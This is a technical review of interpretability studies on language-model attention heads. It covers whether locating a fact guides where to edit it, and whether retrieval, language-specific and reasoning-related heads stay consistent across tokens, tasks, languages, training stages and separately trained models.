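*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the expectation that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The experiment covered feed-forward layers, not attention heads, but the reasoning applies to both.

To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject, such as "Paris", and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers. They then used ROME, an editing method, to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer. If locating a fact showed where to edit it, edits should have worked best in the layers where restoration had the largest effect.

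The correlation between the location results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and close to zero in most other layers. Layer choice alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the location results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

One weakness of these numbers is that edits achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible change on average in every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation in success to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods, models and measures of success. Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task to resemble the location test as closely as possible. They found some relationship between the test's results and editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

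This doesn't show that the facts were stored somewhere else. An edit in one layer can override what another layer contributes, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. For the same reason, improving a model's answers by strengthening a head does not show that the model normally relies on that head to produce them.

### Results that hold up

No result in the earlier sections passes all these tests, but several pass most of them. The maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B matter under both zero and mean ablation, and on a second dataset. Nikankin and colleagues independently found the two most important ones by resampling. The main missing test is a comparison with random heads from the same layers.

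The heads that retrieve evidence in Qwen3-VL-8B have been tested with that comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues also blocked only these heads' attention to the evidence, a much narrower intervention than removing them, and accuracy still collapsed. In text models, removing the retrieval heads found by Wu and colleagues hurt performance on needle-in-a-haystack tests with new needles and on news articles, while removing as many random heads did almost no harm. Removing the induction heads in GPT-2 small also does more harm than removing matched controls, but in the two larger GPT-2 models, removing only the five clearest induction heads has little effect.

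The probing studies provide weaker evidence. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the inference heads matter under all three replacements, but the experiment has no same-layer control, and the size of the maths result depends heavily on which replacement is used. Evidence that a set of heads is sufficient is even rarer. The clearest case comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who kept only six heads for simple arithmetic but also kept every feed-forward network.

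## Whether the same heads do the work across inputs, tasks and models

An average drop in a benchmark score does not show whether a model uses the same heads for every question, or even for every word of one answer. Retrieval is the easiest ability to check, because researchers can see which heads attend to the right token at each step.

### Retrieval heads from one token to the next

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a random string of characters in a long text and asked five models to repeat it. Wu, Wang and colleagues had averaged each head's retrieval score over many tests. Lin and colleagues instead recorded which heads were active at each token of the answer, counting a head as active if it gave its largest attention weight to the matching token in the hidden string.

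In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at any one step, but 238 were active at some step. In Qwen3-8B, the average was 20 of 1,152 heads, and 415 were active at some step. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than half of the active heads typically stayed active for the next token. The all-or-nothing score may exaggerate this turnover, since a small shift in attention can move a head's largest weight off the needle.

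To test whether the heads active at each step matter more than a fixed list of top retrieval heads, the researchers ran each step normally, then reran it with the active heads masked. With those heads masked, Llama-3.1-8B failed at nearly every text length and needle position. It failed much less often when they masked the same average number of heads from the fixed list. Results were similar on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

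In a further test, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero as the number of masked active heads rose to 20. The model partly compensated by activating about five to seven heads from the fixed top 20, but Lin and colleagues conclude that the active heads are irreplaceable.

The comparison favours the active heads because the researchers chose them for reading the right token at that moment. Thirteen heads from a fixed list will include some idle ones and miss some active ones. The model therefore needs the heads that are currently reading the needle, but those heads could all belong to one fixed, somewhat larger group.

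### A fixed pool with changing members

Lin and colleagues argue against a fixed group of heads. They compared the active heads with fixed lists using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For Llama-3.1-8B, the index fell from 0.35 with the top 20 heads to 0.21 with the top 50 and 0.124 with the top 100. They take this decline as evidence that even a long fixed list misses most of the active heads.

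But the index has to fall once the list is much longer than the active set. If 13 heads are active and all of them are on a list of 100, the index is only 13/100, or 0.13. The observed 0.124 is close to this maximum, so nearly all the active heads must be on the list. In general,

Jaccard index = s / (k + a − s)

where k is the length of the list, a is the number of active heads and s is the number of active heads on the list. With a = 13, solving for s gives about 8.6 heads for the top 20, 11 for the top 50 and 12.4 for the top 100.

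These estimates use averages, and the number of active heads varies a lot between steps, so the figure for the top 20 is only approximate. The conclusion about the top 100 is safer. The two sets together always contain at least 100 heads, so the index at any step is at most s/100. An average index of 0.1236 therefore requires an average of at least 12.36 active heads on the list, out of 12.97. The same calculation works for the other models:

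| Model | Active heads per step | Heads active at some step | Jaccard index with top 100 | Highest possible index | Minimum share of activity from the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.096 | 0.097 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.180 | 0.202 | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 98% |
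| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 98% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, at least 138 heads outside the top 100 were active at some point, but together they accounted for less than 5 per cent of the activity. Retrieval seems to use a pool of perhaps a tenth of the heads, in combinations that change from token to token.

Lin and colleagues also point out that the entropy of head activity is 3.8, compared with 3.0 if 20 heads were equally active. But the 3.0 figure assumes that only one head is active at a time. If 13 of the same 20 heads were active at every step, each equally often, their formula would give 5.6.

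A fixed list of heads also works fairly well. Lin and colleagues used five heads to choose which passages a model could see while answering HotpotQA questions. They compared keeping the same five heads throughout with using a small network to predict the best five at each step. Predicting the heads at each step raised the share of exactly correct answers from 39.8 to 45.6 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it from 42.8 to 38.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. In the other three models, it raised the share by less than two points.

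### Heads found with one task and removed on another

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested whether each retrieval task has its own heads. They wrote eight tasks that involve extracting facts from US companies' annual filings, and ranked the retrieval heads for each task in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then removed the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

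Within each model, removing the heads found with one task generally impaired performance on the other tasks too. The models had little in common in which task's heads were most damaging to remove. After the researchers allowed for the number of heads removed, the results in one model explained only 2 to 15 per cent of the variation in another. The models were more alike in which tasks were easiest to disrupt (18 to 59 per cent), perhaps because some tasks are harder.

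This is a problem for naming heads after tasks. A researcher who finds and tests heads using only questions about revenue might call them revenue heads, even though they help extract many kinds of fact. The multiple-choice head that looked specific to biology is a similar case. A head's name should describe the full range of tasks that removing it affects, and researchers can find that range only by testing other tasks.

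All eight tasks ask for a fact from the same kind of document, so the broad transfer doesn't show that one pool of heads handles every kind of retrieval. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compared heads' retrieval scores across a wider range of tasks. Scores on most realistic tasks resembled those on simplified versions of the same tasks, but scores for question answering were much less similar to scores for finding which document to cite.

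Heads for some functions are also more consistent across datasets than heads for others. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that help a model recognise which answers a few-shot prompt allows from heads that help it match inputs to the right answers. The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while the matching heads varied substantially. In three Llama models, removing the top 3 per cent of recognition heads identified using film-review sentiment reduced accuracy to near zero on three other datasets. The effect was weaker on two more datasets and in Qwen models.

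A head can also belong to a shared pool but work differently for each task. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied how words in a prompt affect a model's answer, depending on how the words are related. In each of two models, separate searches for narrow types of relation found 79 of the 80 heads that a general search had found. Yet interventions transferred much better within a type of relation than between families.

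### Wording and prompt format

A prompt can specify a task with examples or a description. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the function-vector heads for these two formats on about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. The two formats shared seven of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B.

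Even four shared heads is about ten times the overlap expected by chance, so the model does use some of the same heads for both formats. Comparing only the top 20 may also understate the overlap, since a head ranked fifth for examples and twenty-fifth for instructions doesn't count as shared. This matters more for instructions, because their effects were spread over more heads. The researchers also used the heads found with one format to build function vectors for the other. Heads found with instructions usually worked better for examples than heads found with examples did for instructions.

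Evidence is mixed on whether small changes of wording affect which components a model uses. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced the important connections between components separately for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups that shared almost no important connections.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found more stability in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Rewording an instruction to rate a text changed the important connections about as much as drawing a new sample of texts did. The Jaccard index for components stayed above 0.45 in every comparison, which for two equally long lists means that they share more than 60 per cent of their components. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that paraphrasing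 prompts changed circuits less than resampling the data did. Part of this disagreement may arise because averaging over many prompts hides differences between individual ones.

Heads may also be more stable than the connections between them, and a list of heads would miss differences in those connections. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the Mary and John task one prompt at a time. They split each head's attention score into singular directions and looked for the earlier components that wrote to those directions. In GPT-2 small, the signals that heads received depended on the order of the names. In a version of the task with four languages, the model reused many components but often sent language-specific signals between them. More closely related languages had more similar circuits.

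### Heads for particular languages

In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) repeated the needle test in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. They translated the needles and hid them in Wikipedia text in each language.

| Model | Retrieval heads in any language | Found in all five languages | Found in only one |
|---|---|---|---|
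| Llama-3.1-8B | 183 | 84 (46%) | 22 (12%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 203 | 117 (58%) | 27 (13%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 212 | 88 (42%) | 55 (26%) |

This much sharing is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for language-specific heads is weaker, because Patel and colleagues counted any head with an average score of at least 0.01, a tenth of the cutoff that Wu, Wang and colleagues used. A head that scores 0.011 in German and 0.009 in the other languages would therefore count as specific to German.

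Patel and colleagues also looked for "retrieval-transition" heads, which find a fact in one language while the model writes it in another. When the needle is in English and the answer is in German, such a head gives its largest attention weight to the English word that matches the German word being written. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the top 15 retrieval-transition heads for German were also among the top 15 German retrieval heads.

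They then masked 25 heads of each type on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual set of multiple-choice questions, with the question and answer in the same language. Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell from 36.6 to 28.8 without its retrieval heads and to 17.9 without its transition heads, while masking random heads lowered it by half a point. Without transition heads, its German score was 7.1, below the score of about 10 expected from guessing among ten options, so the model had probably often stopped giving usable answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transition heads mattered more on average, but the retrieval heads mattered more in Chinese.

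*Focusing on Language* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found stronger evidence of specialisation by measuring how well models predict ordinary text. The researchers used gradients to score each head's importance for a language, then removed the top 2 per cent, leaving out heads that were important in every language. In Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, removing the Chinese heads raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Chinese text from 8.7 to 14.1, while removing random heads raised it only to 8.9. Removing the Chinese heads had less effect on English text, where perplexity rose from 8.2 to 9.6. For nearly every language tested, prediction worsened most when that language's own heads were removed.

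Removing the heads that were important in every language, about 1 per cent of the total in Aya-23-8B, lowered the average score for summarising articles from 78.5 to 66.2, while removing random heads lowered it to 77.7. But the Hindi score fell by less than two points, so these heads may not be equally important in all languages. The important heads were mostly in early layers, so removing random heads from the same layers would have been a more informative control.

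*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026), a smaller study of the same model, masked the heads in the last 12 layers one at a time and tested the model on 500 questions in both English and Hindi. Some heads affected only one language and others affected both. With 384 heads, some of these apparent differences could be due to chance.

Copying a fact from a text is much the same operation in any language, while predicting the next word requires knowing a particular language's vocabulary and grammar. It would therefore make sense for retrieval heads to be more widely shared than the heads Liu and colleagues found.

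### What further training changes

Retrieval heads mostly survive further training. Wu, Wang and colleagues found high correlations between the retrieval heads of base models and those of their chat versions, and Wang and colleagues later found the same in models that had learned to process sound and video. When heads were ranked by their role in text retrieval, the rankings in the SALMONN models correlated at 0.97 or more with those in the vision-language models they came from. The trained models also still depended on these heads. Removing the top 5 per cent of heads from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B cut its accuracy at finding a spoken number from 98.3 per cent to zero, while removing random heads from the same layers left it at 96.9 per cent.

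Training a model to follow instructions also seems to preserve the heads it uses to learn from examples. Davidson and colleagues found as many heads used for both examples and instructions in the base Llama models as in their instruction-trained versions. In some other models, adding a function vector from the instruction-trained version to the base version substantially raised the base version's accuracy, so the base version could already use such a vector even though it was worse at producing one.

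Training a model to reason may bring more attention heads into use. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits before and after several kinds of training and called heads "emergent" if they appeared only afterwards. Training on written solutions added many emergent heads to the circuit, and most stayed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, added fewer, and these entered and left the circuit as the reward changed. About two thirds of the original heads remained in the circuit after distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs.

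Tests of whether the new heads matter gave inconsistent results. Park and colleagues removed between five and ten of them from two distilled models and tested four sets of mathematics and science questions:

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
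| 7 billion parameters | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |

The smaller model got worse on all four tests, while the larger one improved on three. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so even the 13-point gain is four more correct answers. In another small model, trained on written solutions, removing about ten emergent heads often reduced scores almost to zero. The main comparison includes no random heads.

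The way Park and colleagues traced the circuits also makes it hard to tell which heads are new. They contrasted how the two models begin an answer, with openings such as "To determine the" and "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the emergent heads may therefore handle the new writing style rather than the reasoning. A head could also look new because its score rose slightly and crossed the cutoff.

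One model can use different heads in different modes, even with no further training. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without written reasoning, and Park and colleagues found many more heads in its circuit when the reasoning was off. Removing some of the extra heads raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6 but lowered its AMC score from 67.4 to 61.4.

### The same pattern in different heads

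Two models can both have induction heads but in different places, since head numbers are arbitrary, as Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. A finding about a numbered head applies to one model and perhaps to others trained further from the same weights. Researchers can generalise much more widely about a type of head, but they have to search for it in each model.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how often equivalent heads form when the same design is trained again from a different random start. They trained 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers, the smaller ones 50 times each and the 12-layer ones five times each. They then matched each head in one copy to the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention patterns over 100 prompts.

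Middle layers were generally the least consistent. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity also fell as prompts grew longer. Heads in the early and late layers resembled their neighbours more, which makes a good match easier to find there. Many of the retrieval and arithmetic heads in larger models lie in the middle layers, though Bali and colleagues tested nothing larger than GPT-2 small.

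Separately trained models may build up similar information even when they divide the work among their heads differently. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more consistent between copies of a model than the heads were, although they measured its similarity differently. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of different heads doing the work in larger models. Many heads served several steps of a logical deduction, but in Llama-3.1-8B these were mainly heads that read the relevant information, while in Qwen models they were heads involved in choosing the next step.
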